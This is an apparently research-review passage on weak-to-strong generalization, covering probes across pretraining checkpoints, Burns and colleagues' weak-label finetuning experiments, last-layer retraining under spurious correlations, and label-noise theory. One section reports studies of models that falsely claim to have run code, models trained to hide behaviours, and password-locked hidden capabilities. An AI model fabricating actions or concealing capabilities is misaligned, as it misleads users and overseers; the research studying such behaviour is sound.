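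In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) probed models for the same task they then trained them on. They used 154 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from that of OLMo-7B. They trained each checkpoint on 4,000 labels from a smaller model of the same family and tested it on new examples. The task was to pick the more harmless of two chatbot replies in one dataset (CAI-Harmless) and the more helpful in the other (HH-RLHF).

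Weak-to-strong generalization did not appear in about the first 15 Pythia checkpoints, where the strong model failed to benefit from its pretraining and did poorly. Its accuracy then rose past the supervisor's and levelled off, though it fluctuated between checkpoints.

The researchers measured linear decodability by training a linear classifier on the last token's activations at each layer, using four fifths of the examples for training and the rest for testing. They mainly report results for the final layer. The table shows the correlations with weak-to-strong accuracy over the first 50 checkpoints. R² is the share of the variation in weak-to-strong accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for, and the rank correlation compares only the order of the checkpoints. The last two columns use the model's ordinary pretraining evaluation loss instead of the probe. The correlations for loss are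 negative because a lower loss is better.

| Model and dataset | R², probe | Rank correlation, probe | R², loss | Rank correlation, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, CAI-Harmless | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 | −0.62 |
| Pythia, HH-RLHF | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.37 | −0.51 |
| OLMo, CAI-Harmless | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.35 | −0.47 |
| OLMo, HH-RLHF | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.45 | −0.49 |

For Pythia, the probe predicts weak-to-strong performance substantially better than the loss does. Yao and colleagues state this as a general conclusion, but for OLMo the loss does slightly better by R² on one dataset and better by rank correlation on the other.

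Even the Pythia result does not separate salience from general ability. A model gets better at nearly everything as pretraining continues, including grammar, arithmetic and recognising harmful replies, so two abilities will correlate across checkpoints even if neither affects the other. The loss is only a rough control for general ability, because it averages over all kinds of text. The earliest checkpoints, which do badly on every measure, may also account for much of a high R². This would explain why OLMo's R² on CAI-Harmless is 0.56 when the rank correlation is only 0.39.

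Part of the correlation may also come from the experiment's design. The main text describes the strong model as a linear output layer on a frozen network, although the appendix mentions finetuning. If the network was frozen, the "weak-to-strong model" was a linear probe trained on weak labels, and we should expect its accuracy to correlate with that of a probe trained on correct labels. The experiment also held the number of labels fixed at 4,000, so it did not measure how many labels are needed to reach a given accuracy.

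A better test would compare models that are equally able in general but differ in how clearly they represent one task. Models trained from different random seeds may differ in this way. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) uses Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random initialisations at each size. It builds on earlier evidence that, on many tasks, models of the same size either succeed reliably or fail entirely, depending on the seed. If models of the same size needed fewer labels when the task was easier to decode from their activations, differences in size or training data could not explain the link. Another option is to compare many tasks within one model.

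### What a pretrained starting point adds

Yao and his co-authors also offer a theory of why weak labels work only after pretraining. In their mathematical model, an input x is a vector of d random numbers with extra variance along one direction, v. The correct label is f(v\*·x), where v\* is the true direction and f is a fixed function. The weak supervisor uses a direction that only partly agrees with v\*. The strong model starts with a direction w and adjusts it using the supervisor's labels, one example at a time.

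In many dimensions, a random starting direction is almost at right angles to v\*. With 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine between them is about 1/64, an angle of 89 degrees. The researchers adapt an earlier theorem to show that such a model makes essentially no progress, even with correct labels, if the number of examples grows only in proportion to d and f has no overall linear or quadratic trend (an example is z³ − 3z, for z with mean 0 and variance 1). Without such a trend, a starting direction nearly at right angles to v\* gives training almost no signal to follow.

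They represent pretraining by principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which unlabelled inputs vary most. If the extra variance is large enough and v is close enough to v\*, the strong model starts in a region around v\* where

⟨∇L(w), w − v\*⟩ ≥ μ‖w − v\*‖² − φ‖w − v\*‖

Here ∇L(w) is the gradient of the average loss on the weak labels. Training moves w in the opposite direction, so a small step brings the model closer to v\* whenever the left side is positive. The constant μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the model towards v\*, and φ limits how much the supervisor's errors can distort that pull. The right side is positive as long as the distance to v\* exceeds φ/μ. Training on weak labels therefore improves the model until it is about that close, after which the supervisor's errors can stop further progress. With noisy steps, the theorem similarly shows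 that the expected error shrinks towards a floor set by φ and the step size.

The guarantee requires pretraining to bring the model close to the true direction. For the functions examined, the proven region extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from that direction, though in simulations it reached about 50 degrees. In one simulation, strong models that started with a cosine of 0.7 or 0.9 with the true direction outperformed a supervisor with a cosine of 0.5, but they were already closer than the supervisor before they received any labels. In another simulation, a model that started farther away than the supervisor also overtook it at a suitable learning rate, so starting closer doesn't fully explain the improvement over the supervisor.

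The theorem's condition concerns variance, a different kind of salience from linear decodability. In the earlier example of truth and familiarity, a probe with enough labels could decode truth, but principal component analysis would find the much larger familiarity signal, so the theorem would give no guarantee. A supervisor with unreliable labels may therefore need the truth signal to be large as well as linearly decodable.

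### Predicting decodability before fitting a readout

If prominence matters, a way to measure it without labels for the task would be useful. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, from October 2026, does something close to this for facts about countries, people and other named things. A linear function of a subject's activations can often approximate how a model gets from the subject to an associated fact. On OLMo-3-7B, such a function gave the model's own answer 87.5% of the time for a country's capital, but only 7.5% of the time for a person's father.

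The new method predicts these differences without using the relation. It puts Russia and several other countries into a neutral prompt, such as "Russia is known for". For each of the other countries, it computes a Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in that country's middle-layer activations would change the model's final output. It applies each matrix to the difference between Russia's activations and that country's, then averages the results and uses the average to rank every token in the vocabulary. A relation gets a high score if the model's answers, such as "Moscow" for the capital, tend to rank near the top.

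Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the accuracy of the linear functions. Accounting for how common the answers were and how many subjects shared them raised it to 0.78. The researchers attribute the correlation to salience, arguing that a fact is linearly decodable to the extent that it is already prominent in the subject's activations before any question is asked. In six other models the correlation was weaker, between 0.43 and 0.69. In one of these, Qwen3 8B Base, applying the unembedding to the subject's activations predicted decodability better than the score did (0.79 against 0.66).

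Although no name is "known for" its gender, a linear function did better than predicted at giving a person's gender from a first name, probably because there were only two possible answers. It did worse than predicted at naming a person's parents, where almost every person has a different answer. The method is much better at ranking relations than individual facts. Within a relation, the median correlation between a fact's rank in the neutral readout and its rank in the linear function's output was only 0.24. The study predicts decodability, not the number of labels that finetuning would need, so it supports only the first half of the argument.

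### Counting trained parameters

Another way to measure how much supervision a capability needs is to limit how many parameters training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* finetunes a randomly chosen set of parameters and freezes the rest. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original and fully finetuned models, but closing 95% of it took thousands to tens of thousands. The relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap closed fit a logistic (S-shaped) curve across several model families and kinds of task. For comparison, a linear probe on 4,096 activations has 4,097 parameters.

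*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to look for behaviours that a model shows only in rare circumstances. An earlier search had found prompts that led Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to claim that it had run code when it had not, but none that led it to lash out at the user or recommend hard drugs. The researchers finetuned the model on examples of each behaviour, changing only 5% of the parameters of a LoRA adapter, a small trainable add-on. The fabricated claims reached 64% of the level that training the whole adapter produced, while the other two behaviours reached 0%.

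These percentages are not comparable with the 10 to 100 parameters in the earlier study, because even a small part of an adapter can contain far more than that. The contrast between behaviours also appeared only at intermediate limits, since the model learned nothing with too few parameters and all three behaviours with too many. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained five models to hide one behaviour each. Four quickly recovered their behaviour, but the fifth, which had learned to complete only part of a long task, did not. The researchers suspect that this behaviour is harder to learn because it depends on how a list is handled, not on prose style. The number of parameters needed therefore depends on how hard a behaviour is to produce as well as how prominent it is.

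This measure should agree with a probe when the model represents the answer along one direction but doesn't use that direction in its output, because finetuning then only has to connect the direction to the output. The two measures can disagree when the model has to work the answer out in writing. A probe may find nothing beforehand, yet a small change to the weights may be enough to make the model reason at length. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 recovered substantial reasoning performance in a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and so few examples can hardly have taught the model mathematics. The same paper reports that this did not happen in much smaller versions.

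Excess description length, the measure of information learned in training, is closer to the parameter count than to a linear probe, because both depend on how training changes the model. Donoway and colleagues state that it does not measure information in the model's representations. Lovering's extractability uses the same running total of bits and also allowed every weight to change. The clearest evidence that one can predict a model's choice of features thus comes from a measure that already includes some finetuning.

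Unlike the checkpoint correlations, this yardstick has causal evidence behind it. *Bits That Count* shows in controlled experiments that the amount of information needed depends causally on whether the model already has relevant knowledge. This supports using bits to tell elicitation from teaching, but it does not establish that the prior knowledge has to be linearly decodable.

### When finetuning outperforms a probe

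On many tasks, finetuning the whole model does much better than a well-trained probe, which should be rare if every elicitable capability were already linear in the activations. In reviewing earlier work, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, note that finetuning can generalise better than a linear readout on data like the training set, although it may do worse on shifted data. *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* cites cases in which probes scored higher than finetuning.

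Finetuning may outperform a linear probe because the probe used the wrong layer or token, in which case the information was linear all along, or because finetuning taught the model something new. The gap shows that the model held the capability in a nonlinear form only if neither explanation holds. Hermann and Lampinen's toy network learned an exclusive-or feature, which is not linear in the inputs, when the linear feature was too unreliable to be useful. The network had no pretraining, so it learned the feature during training rather than already holding it. The result does show that low decodability puts a feature at a disadvantage against competing features but doesn't make it unlearnable.

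Anguita and his co-authors' theory suggests why both can be true. They study simple networks in which each input has its own path to the output. Many settings of the weights fit the finetuning data equally well, and training leads to the one with the smallest total penalty. For many initialisations, the penalty on a feature is smaller the more strongly the network used that feature in pretraining. Finetuning then favours the features that pretraining made prominent, but the network can still come to rely on others if they are needed to fit the data. Finetuning can also change the features, which a probe on frozen activations cannot do.

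Experiments on models with hidden capabilities provide less direct evidence. Hofstätter and colleagues trained models to show certain capabilities only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to elicit them without it. Finetuning worked best, and prompting with solved examples worked fairly well. Activation steering, which typically adds a fixed vector to the activations, was not effective. If a single direction had controlled whether the capability appeared, adding the right vector should have been enough. But the researchers may not have found the right vector, and a model can represent an answer linearly even if no single direction controls whether the model uses it.

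A successful probe is therefore more informative than a failed one. If a probe learns the wanted feature from a few dozen labels, and needs more to learn any plausible rival feature, finetuning will probably need few labels too. If the probe fails, finetuning on the same labels is an easy next test, because it can bring out features that a probe cannot find in the frozen activations. Burns and colleagues found that finetuning can do this even when the labels are imperfect.

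## Finetuning on weak labels, then probing for the correct answers

After Burns and colleagues finetuned strong models on a weak supervisor's labels, a linear probe could predict the correct answers from the models' final activations more accurately than before, even though many of the labels were wrong.

### The five conditions

The experiment used a subset of the researchers' 22 language datasets, which cover science questions, ethics, sentiment and other topics. Each task consisted of yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of yes and no answers, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers compared five ways of turning a pretrained model into a classifier. All the probes used the final activations.

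| Condition | Labels for finetuning | Labels for the probe | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on weak labels | none | weak | below 72% |
| Probe on ground truth | none | correct | 72% |
| Finetune on weak labels | weak | no probe | below 78% |
| Finetune on weak labels, then probe on ground truth | weak | correct | 78% |
| Finetune on ground truth | correct | no probe | 82% |

Burns and colleagues plot the two results that use only weak labels without stating exact figures, so the table gives upper limits for them.

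With correct labels, finetuning the whole network scored ten points higher than probing the original one. Finetuning on weak labels first raised the probe's accuracy by six points, which closed 60% of this gap:

(78 − 72) / (82 − 72) = 6 / 10

Put another way, the probe went from 28 mistakes in every 100 answers to 22. (The 60% is not a PGR, which starts from the weak supervisor's accuracy instead of the probe's.)

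The finetuned model's own answers were noticeably less accurate than the probe's, which were 78% accurate. Like the probe, the model's output layer is a linear readout of the final activations, but it was trained on the weak labels. The activations therefore contained enough information for more accurate answers than the model gave.

The last step requires correct labels, so the experiment tests what the model represents and is not a method for reaching 78% with weak labels alone. Burns and colleagues suggest finetuning on weak labels to make a concept more linear, then eliciting it with simpler probe-based methods. Those methods would need new information, such as a small number of correct labels. Another probe fitted to the same weak labels would probably reproduce the finetuned model's output layer, which is already a linear readout trained on them.

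A probe trained on weak labels can outperform the model that produced them, even if the activations don't change. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label photographs, and 56.6% of its labels were correct. They then trained a linear probe on these labels, using the frozen activations of a much better vision model that had been trained without labels. The probe reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 74.9% for one trained on correct labels. In the five-condition experiment, finetuning seems to have improved the features as well.

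### Running the comparison

Someone with a dataset of correct labels can run the same test on their own task. The procedure below adds a few precautions to the original design.

1. Divide the questions into four sets, keeping related examples together. Train the weak supervisor on set A with correct labels.
2. Have the supervisor label the other three sets. Save its probabilities, not just its yes-or-no decisions.
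3. Finetune the strong model on set B, using the supervisor's probabilities as labels. Burns and colleagues trained for two passes over the data and stopped early according to accuracy on held-out weak labels. Stopping according to the correct labels would let them influence the features.
4. Freeze the finetuned model and an untouched copy of the original. Run sets C and D through both and store the activations from every layer.
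5. Fit the same kind of probe to both models' activations on set C, with the same correct labels. Choose the layer and penalty separately for each model, using part of set C for validation.
6. Compare the probes on set D, both layer by layer and at each model's best layer.

Sets B and C need to be separate because finetuning can make a model memorise its training labels, including the wrong ones. Activations on those examples may then reflect the memorised label more strongly than activations on new examples would. A probe trained on those activations would learn to rely on a signal that changes at test time.

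With 1,000 test examples, the difference between two independent accuracies of 72% and 78% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so a six-point gain would be fairly clear. With 100 examples, the standard error is about six points, about as large as the gain. Testing both probes on the same questions usually reduces this error somewhat. Finetuning also varies from run to run, so it's worth repeating the whole procedure with several random seeds.

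### What else could raise the probe's score

The simplest alternative explanation is that finetuning taught the model to imitate its supervisor, and the probe then combined the imitation with features the model already had. Two mediocre sources of information can be surprisingly good together. Suppose the original model's probe is 72% accurate and the supervisor 70% (an invented figure), and each gives a graded score with normally distributed errors. Those accuracies put the average score for a correct answer 0.583 and 0.524 standard deviations above the decision threshold. If the errors are independent, the best weighted sum has a distance of

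√(0.583² + 0.524²) = 0.784

which corresponds to an accuracy of 78%. The combination would thus produce the whole observed gain without making any feature more linear. In practice the gain would be smaller, since some questions are hard for both models and their errors overlap.

The control is to give the supervisor's prediction to the original model's probe as one extra input:

p(correct) = σ(w·h + c·s + b)

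Here h is the original model's activation vector, s is the log-odds log(q/(1 − q)) of the supervisor's probability q, and c is the weight the probe learns for s. If this probe also reaches 78%, imitation is enough to explain the result. Burns and colleagues saved the weak predictions on their test sets for another purpose but did not report this comparison. They found signs that larger strong models have more trouble imitating a weak supervisor, which makes imitation a less likely explanation for those models but doesn't rule it out.

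Finetuning may also have moved information that was already linearly decodable in a middle layer to the final one. The original experiment could not detect this because it probed only the final activations, but comparing each model at its best layer would. If the original model reaches 78% at some middle layer, a person with correct labels gains nothing from the weak finetuning and could have probed that layer instead. The move would still matter for the model's behaviour, since the output layer takes only the final activations as input. The largest average improvement that Odonnat and colleagues got by probing somewhere other than the final layer was 3.5 points. A move that added that much would explain more than half of a six-point gain, though their models and tasks were different.

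Another possibility is that almost any finetuning on these inputs would help, for example by adapting the model to the format of the questions. One control is to finetune on the same inputs with shuffled labels, but a model can only fit random labels by memorising them, which may damage its features. A lower score would then exaggerate the benefit of the weak labels. Finetuning on a different but learnable task is a fairer control. For the science questions, the model could learn to classify whether each question is about biology, which uses the same texts and format but provides no information about which answers are right. If probing for correctness improves as much after this training, the improvement did not come from the content of the weak labels.

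The size of the probe's training set can also affect the result. Finetuning might only make the feature easier to extract, in which case a probe on the original activations would reach the same accuracy with enough labels. Learning curves for both models can distinguish this from a lasting difference in accuracy, and can also reveal a badly fitted probe. In a separate set of probing experiments, Burns and colleagues relied on early stopping and used no penalty on large weights. It would be useful to know whether a carefully tuned penalty changes the 72%.

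Of these comparisons, Burns and colleagues published only the basic one, between the original and finetuned models at the final layer. No later study appears to have added the weak-prediction, all-layer or shuffled-label controls for models trained on weak labels. The different-task control has a published counterpart in image classification.

### Biased training data in image models

Burns and colleagues compared their finding to one from work on spurious correlations, where a rival feature predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied networks trained on such data. In one of their datasets, Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images of birds pasted onto other backgrounds. The background matches the type of bird in all but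 240 of the 4,795 training images, or about 95% of them.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background. It was just 38.4% for a network trained on data with no exceptions to the correlation between the two. The same network reached 94% on the same birds against plain grey, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on data without the correlation. The first network had therefore learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

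To correct this, Kirichenko and her co-authors froze the network except for its last layer, which they replaced with one fitted by logistic regression on a small set (about 500 images for Waterbirds) in which all the combinations were equally common. The method amounts to a linear probe on ground-truth labels after finetuning on biased data. It also improved worst-group accuracy on two text datasets with BERT, though by less.

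| Dataset | Wanted feature | Rival feature | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | type of bird | background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | hair colour | gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | relation between two sentences | words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
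| CivilComments | toxicity | mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages fell because they weight each group by its share of the training data, where relying on the rival feature usually pays off.

These gains mostly measure how bad the old output layer was. To find out whether the biased training improved the features, one has to compare the retrained network with a probe on the network before that training. Kirichenko and colleagues also made this comparison, using networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A new last layer trained on the ImageNet features alone reached 88.7% on the worst group in Waterbirds and 73.1% on the worst group in CelebA. Finetuning on the biased data added about four points on Waterbirds and 15 on CelebA's hair-colour task. The comparable gain in the language experiment was six points.

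The different-task control uses images that stack a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of an image that is harder to classify, which shows one of two other digits, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network on the easy digits alone, then fitted a new last layer to classify the harder image. It reached 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles. Networks trained on the full images did better on all three when the easy digit agreed with the label 95% or 99% of the time, so features learned for the easy task could not explain their whole result.

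When the easy digit always agreed with the label, training on the full images still helped with the harder digits (99% against 92%) but gave no clear advantage for clothing or vehicles. A network can apparently learn a difficult feature alongside a much easier one if the easy feature sometimes disagrees with the label. When they always agree, the easy feature is enough to predict the label, so training may do little to develop the difficult one. This fits Hermann and Lampinen's earlier finding that training sometimes made a feature harder to decode.

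*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) helps to explain why a new last layer is often enough. Qiu, Kuang and Goel trained small networks to learn a rule about strings of +1s and −1s, in data where a simpler rival rule usually gave the same answer. The hidden units separated into two groups, one for each rule, and retraining the last layer reduced the weights on the rival group. The networks kept their representation of the rival rule even after they had learned the intended one. They learned the intended rule more slowly when the rival was simpler or agreed with it more often, so stopping training early could leave the intended rule poorly represented.

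If the features are good and only their weights are wrong, specialised training methods should offer little advantage once the last layer is retrained. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found this to be true of a method that gives extra weight to the worst-performing group during training. The method produced a much better classifier than ordinary training did, but the two performed similarly after the last layer was retrained.

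### When training makes the wanted feature harder to read

The image experiments differ from weak supervision, in which the supervisor gives some wrong labels. Every bird in Waterbirds has the correct label, and the network goes wrong only because the training set contains so few exceptions. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022) came closer to weak supervision in *Freeze then Train* by flipping some of the labels in the image datasets.

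Their theory considers a linear network with a wanted feature and a rival one. Each feature matches the training label apart from some random noise, with variance η²_wanted for the first and η²_rival for the second. The combination that best predicts the training labels gives the wanted feature a share of the weight equal to

α = η²_rival / (η²_wanted + η²_rival)

If the wanted feature and its rival are equally noisy, each gets half the weight. If the noise on the wanted feature has twice the standard deviation, that feature gets only a fifth, and a network with few hidden units represents a mixture that is mostly the rival. A new last layer can amplify the mixture to recover the wanted feature, but it also amplifies the rival's noise. Ye et al. prove that retraining the last layer comes close to the best possible error when the wanted feature is much less noisy than the rival. When the wanted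 feature is much noisier, the error can be many times larger.

They tested this by measuring how much finetuning pretrained features changed the accuracy of a retrained last layer. On images that combined an object with a digit, they separately varied how often the object and the digit disagreed with the label. Finetuning raised accuracy by as much as 6.7 points when the object matched the label more often than the digit did, and lowered it by as much as 12 points when the digit matched more often. On Waterbirds, finetuning raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points with no flipped labels and lowered it by 5.5 points with 10% flipped. It already lowered accuracy with 6% flipped, just above the 5% of images in which the background disagreed with the label. On CelebA, the gain shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5 but did not become a loss, so finetuning does not always start to hurt at the point the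 linear theory predicts.

Preserving some of the original features is a partial remedy. Ye and colleagues used principal component analysis to select features from the pretrained network, froze them, and trained a second copy of the network alongside them. With 10% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, worst-group accuracy after retraining rose from 87.6% to 92.4%. In a simple version for language models, the probe would take activations from both the original and the finetuned model as input.

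Under this theory, the result of Burns and colleagues may depend on what the strong model can represent. A feature that predicted the supervisor's answers, as a human simulator does, would match the weak labels with little or no noise. If the strong model already had such a feature, finetuning might make the correct answers harder to read from its activations. The observed gain makes sense if the strong model has trouble predicting the supervisor's mistakes. Models that are very good at predicting their human supervisors might not show the same gain.

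A retrained last layer can score well and still depend on the rival feature. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. In the training set, coloured patches appeared next to nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but it lowered accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7% and overall accuracy from 90.1% to 87.4%.

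About 96% of the new layer's weights were zero, but some of the units with nonzero weights responded to both lesions and patches. Such a unit was active over the lesion when a photograph contained only a lesion, but its activity shifted to the patch when one was present. No weight for such a unit can separate the two. The networks of Qiu and colleagues, whose inputs were artificial, were more neatly divided. Le and her co-authors caution that their result comes from a single medical dataset and that the heat maps they used to locate each unit's activity may be inaccurate.

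The skin results suggest that, after finetuning on weak labels, the probe should also be scored separately on the examples the supervisor labelled correctly and those it labelled wrongly. A probe that averages 78% could still be following the supervisor's labels too closely. For instance, if the supervisor is right on 70% of the examples, a probe that scores 95% on those and 38% on the rest averages 78%.

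### Later tests in language models

Few studies have tried to test the effect in language models since 2023, and none is as direct as the original experiment. Yao and colleagues measured decodability across pretraining checkpoints, but their correlations do not show whether weak labels changed it.

In *Explanation, Debate, Align*, the closest thing to a replication, Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2024) report that probes for several language concepts improved after training on weak labels, with larger gains for sentiment than for intent. This is weak evidence because they show the gains in a chart without giving figures in the text, and describe no controls for imitation, layer or training on other labels. They also say that they accessed GPT-4-family models through OpenAI's API and replaced the output layer, but don't explain how they obtained the activations that a linear probe needs. Several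 of their other results, such as a rise in PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with one training method, closely repeat figures from Burns and colleagues, so it is hard to treat the paper as an independent confirmation.

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) tests whether models know when they are likely to be wrong. It reports that the correlation between models' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before finetuning to 0.73 after. The increase is large, but the method of measuring confidence also changed. The untrained models stated their confidence in words, while a linear probe supplied it for the finetuned ones. The paper acknowledges this difference and argues, correctly, that an untrained probe would give arbitrary outputs. But one could train a probe on the frozen original model, as Burns and colleagues did to get their 72%.

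Other evidence suggests that such a probe would do considerably better than the verbal reports. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes on unmodified open models and compared them with the same models' stated confidence. On factual recall and logical reasoning, the probes nearly halved the calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) and raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.15. The improvements were smaller on mathematics. Part of the increase from 0.04 to 0.73 may therefore have come from using a probe, but the study behind that increase was not designed in a way that shows how much.

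*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Llama-3.1-8B, offers a better-matched comparison. In one run, the model answered multiple-choice questions, and its probabilities for the options were used to measure its uncertainty. In a separate run, it stated its confidence. Before finetuning, these reports matched the measured uncertainty better than chance, and finetuning improved the match. A linear readout of the activations at the point where the model reported its confidence also recovered more of the uncertainty after finetuning.

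In a second task, the model learned from a binary signal alone whether to answer a question or hand it to someone else, and this also improved its numerical confidence reports. Like weak labels, the signal contained less information than the training brought out. However, these labels are coarse rather than mistaken, so the result does not show that a model can learn to represent the truth more clearly from wrong answers.

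The study is probably also an example of relocation. The uncertainty was already present in the probabilities the model gave when it answered directly, and training made it easier to read in the activations from which the model reports confidence. The researchers similarly describe the change as routing an existing signal into reports and decisions. Altering the activations along the relevant directions changed the confidence reports but left the accuracy of the answers largely intact. This supports the finding more strongly than a probe's score alone could, but the evidence comes from only one model, with eight billion parameters.

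## Which label errors a model averages out and which it learns

A strong model trained on labels from a supervisor that is wrong on 30% of examples can end up almost always right, or it can make the same mistakes. The outcome depends less on the number of mistakes than on whether the strong model can predict them. Mistakes it can't predict partly cancel during training, but it may learn predictable ones as part of the task.

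### Random flips weaken the signal but keep its direction

Let the correct label y be +1 or −1, and suppose the supervisor flips it with probability e, regardless of the input. The average weak label ỹ for that input is

E[ỹ] = (1 − e)·y + e·(−y) = (1 − 2e)·y

At an error rate of e = 0.3, the average label is 0.4y, where y = ±1 is the true label. If each training step pushes the model's output towards the label it sees, the average push still points towards the truth, with 0.4 times the strength it would have with correct labels. A logistic regression trained on such labels would ideally give a positive example a probability of 0.7 instead of 1, which leads to the same decision.

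The flips shrink the signal to 0.4 of its size but leave the random variation in the updates about the same, so finding a faint feature takes about six times as many labels (1/0.4² ≈ 6). When the model represents several examples in the same way, training on them effectively takes the majority of their labels. If each label is right 70% of the time, the majority of 25 is right 98% of the time.

Averaging also fails if the model memorises individual labels. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tested this by flipping some of the positive and negative labels on Yelp reviews. With 20% flipped, three models lost 0.6 to 3.7 points of accuracy. With 40% flipped, Llama-2-7B fell from 94.1% to 85.1%, GPT-2 from 91.3% to 75.5% and the half-billion-parameter Qwen2 from 94.4% to 57.7%, although most of the labels were still correct. Llama-2 did better with 30% flipped than with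 20%, so differences of a few points probably mean little.

A weak supervisor such as a finetuned GPT-2 always gives the same answer to the same question, so its errors can be random only in the sense that nothing in the strong model's features separates the questions it gets wrong from those it gets right. Let y = ±1 be the correct label, and let e(x) be the error rate among inputs that the strong model represents like x. The average label for those inputs is (1 − 2e(x))·y, which has the correct sign as long as e(x) is below one half. If 30% of the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, e(x) is 0.3 everywhere and the average label always has the correct sign. If the supervisor is always wrong on one kind of question that the strong model can recognise, e(x) is 1 for that kind and the average label has the wrong sign there, however accurate the supervisor is overall.

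### How noisy labels can make a feature linear

This explains why a model's answers can stay accurate despite noisy labels, but not why its features would improve. A small example helps explain that. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a label equal to their product, y = x₁·x₂. As in the earlier example with two wordings of the question, logistic regression on the inputs does no better than guessing. But a hidden unit that computes h = |x₁ + x₂| outputs 2 when the inputs match and 0 when they differ, so y = h − 1, and a linear probe on h classifies every input correctly.

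A model can learn this unit from noisy labels. Suppose the unit starts as |0.3x₁ + 0.1x₂|, which is 0.4 when the inputs match and 0.2 when they differ. The average product of the unit's value and the correct label is ½(0.4) − ½(0.2) = 0.1. For any two positive weights, this average equals the smaller weight. Training to increase the average therefore raises the smaller weight until it equals the larger one. Both then grow together, and the unit becomes a multiple of |x₁ + x₂|. Flipping 30% of the labels multiplies the average and its gradient by 0.4, so the unit follows the same path 2.5 times more slowly, apart from random fluctuations.

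*Random Feature Amplification* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2022) proves a version of this result for a two-layer network. The data form four tight clusters in d dimensions, arranged like the four combinations of x₁ and x₂, and an adversary may corrupt a small share of the labels. At first, most hidden units have a correlation of only about 1/√d with a cluster's centre. One large training step raises that correlation to a level that does not shrink as d grows. After a short period of training, the network gives the correct answer on every training example, including the mislabelled ones, and its hidden activations have changed substantially. The proof requires the share of corrupted labels to be below an unspecified constant (the paper's illustration uses 15%), so the adversary cannot mislabel most of any cluster.

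The example needs the absolute value because an invertible linear change to the activations cannot raise the best accuracy a linear probe can achieve. If finetuning turned h into h′ = Ah for an invertible matrix A, every probe w on the old activations would have an equivalent on the new ones, since w·h = (A⁻ᵀw)·h′. Such a change can still reduce the number of labels a regularized probe needs. If finetuning made the truth signal ten times larger, the probe could use a weight one tenth the size, and the penalty on that weight would be a hundred times smaller. The rise from 72% to 78% in the probes of Burns and colleagues therefore required a nonlinear change in the final activations, unless the probe on the original model had too few labels or was poorly fitted.

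### Errors that the model can predict

Suppose a supervisor mislabels the longest 30% of prompts and labels the rest correctly. Its accuracy is 70%, the same as if 30% of the labels were flipped at random. Let s be +1 for short prompts and −1 for long ones, so that the weak label is ỹ = s·y. A model that represents both length and truth can fit these labels perfectly. If its final activations keep only the prediction ỹ, a probe trained on any number of correct labels will reach only 70% accuracy, because it can't tell from the activations which predictions to reverse. If truth was linearly decodable before finetuning, training on the weak labels has made it harder to decode.

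It may not help if the model keeps the length as well, because the correct label is then another product, s·ỹ. If "yes" and "no" are equally common among both long and short prompts, a linear probe stays at 70% accuracy, though a probe on an earlier layer might still recover y.

Burns and colleagues compared predictable and random errors on SciQ, using linear probes instead of finetuning. They built weak supervisors from a single model's activations, using only the first k entries of each activation vector. A probe on the whole vector can copy such a supervisor exactly by ignoring the other entries. A full probe trained on about 13,000 of the supervisor's labels was not much more accurate than the supervisor. The researchers then replaced the weak labels with correct ones and randomly flipped enough of them to match the supervisor's accuracy. The full probe was much more accurate than these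 labels. In a third test, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 entries. The full probe ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been without the flips, so it had averaged out the added noise and learned the original errors.

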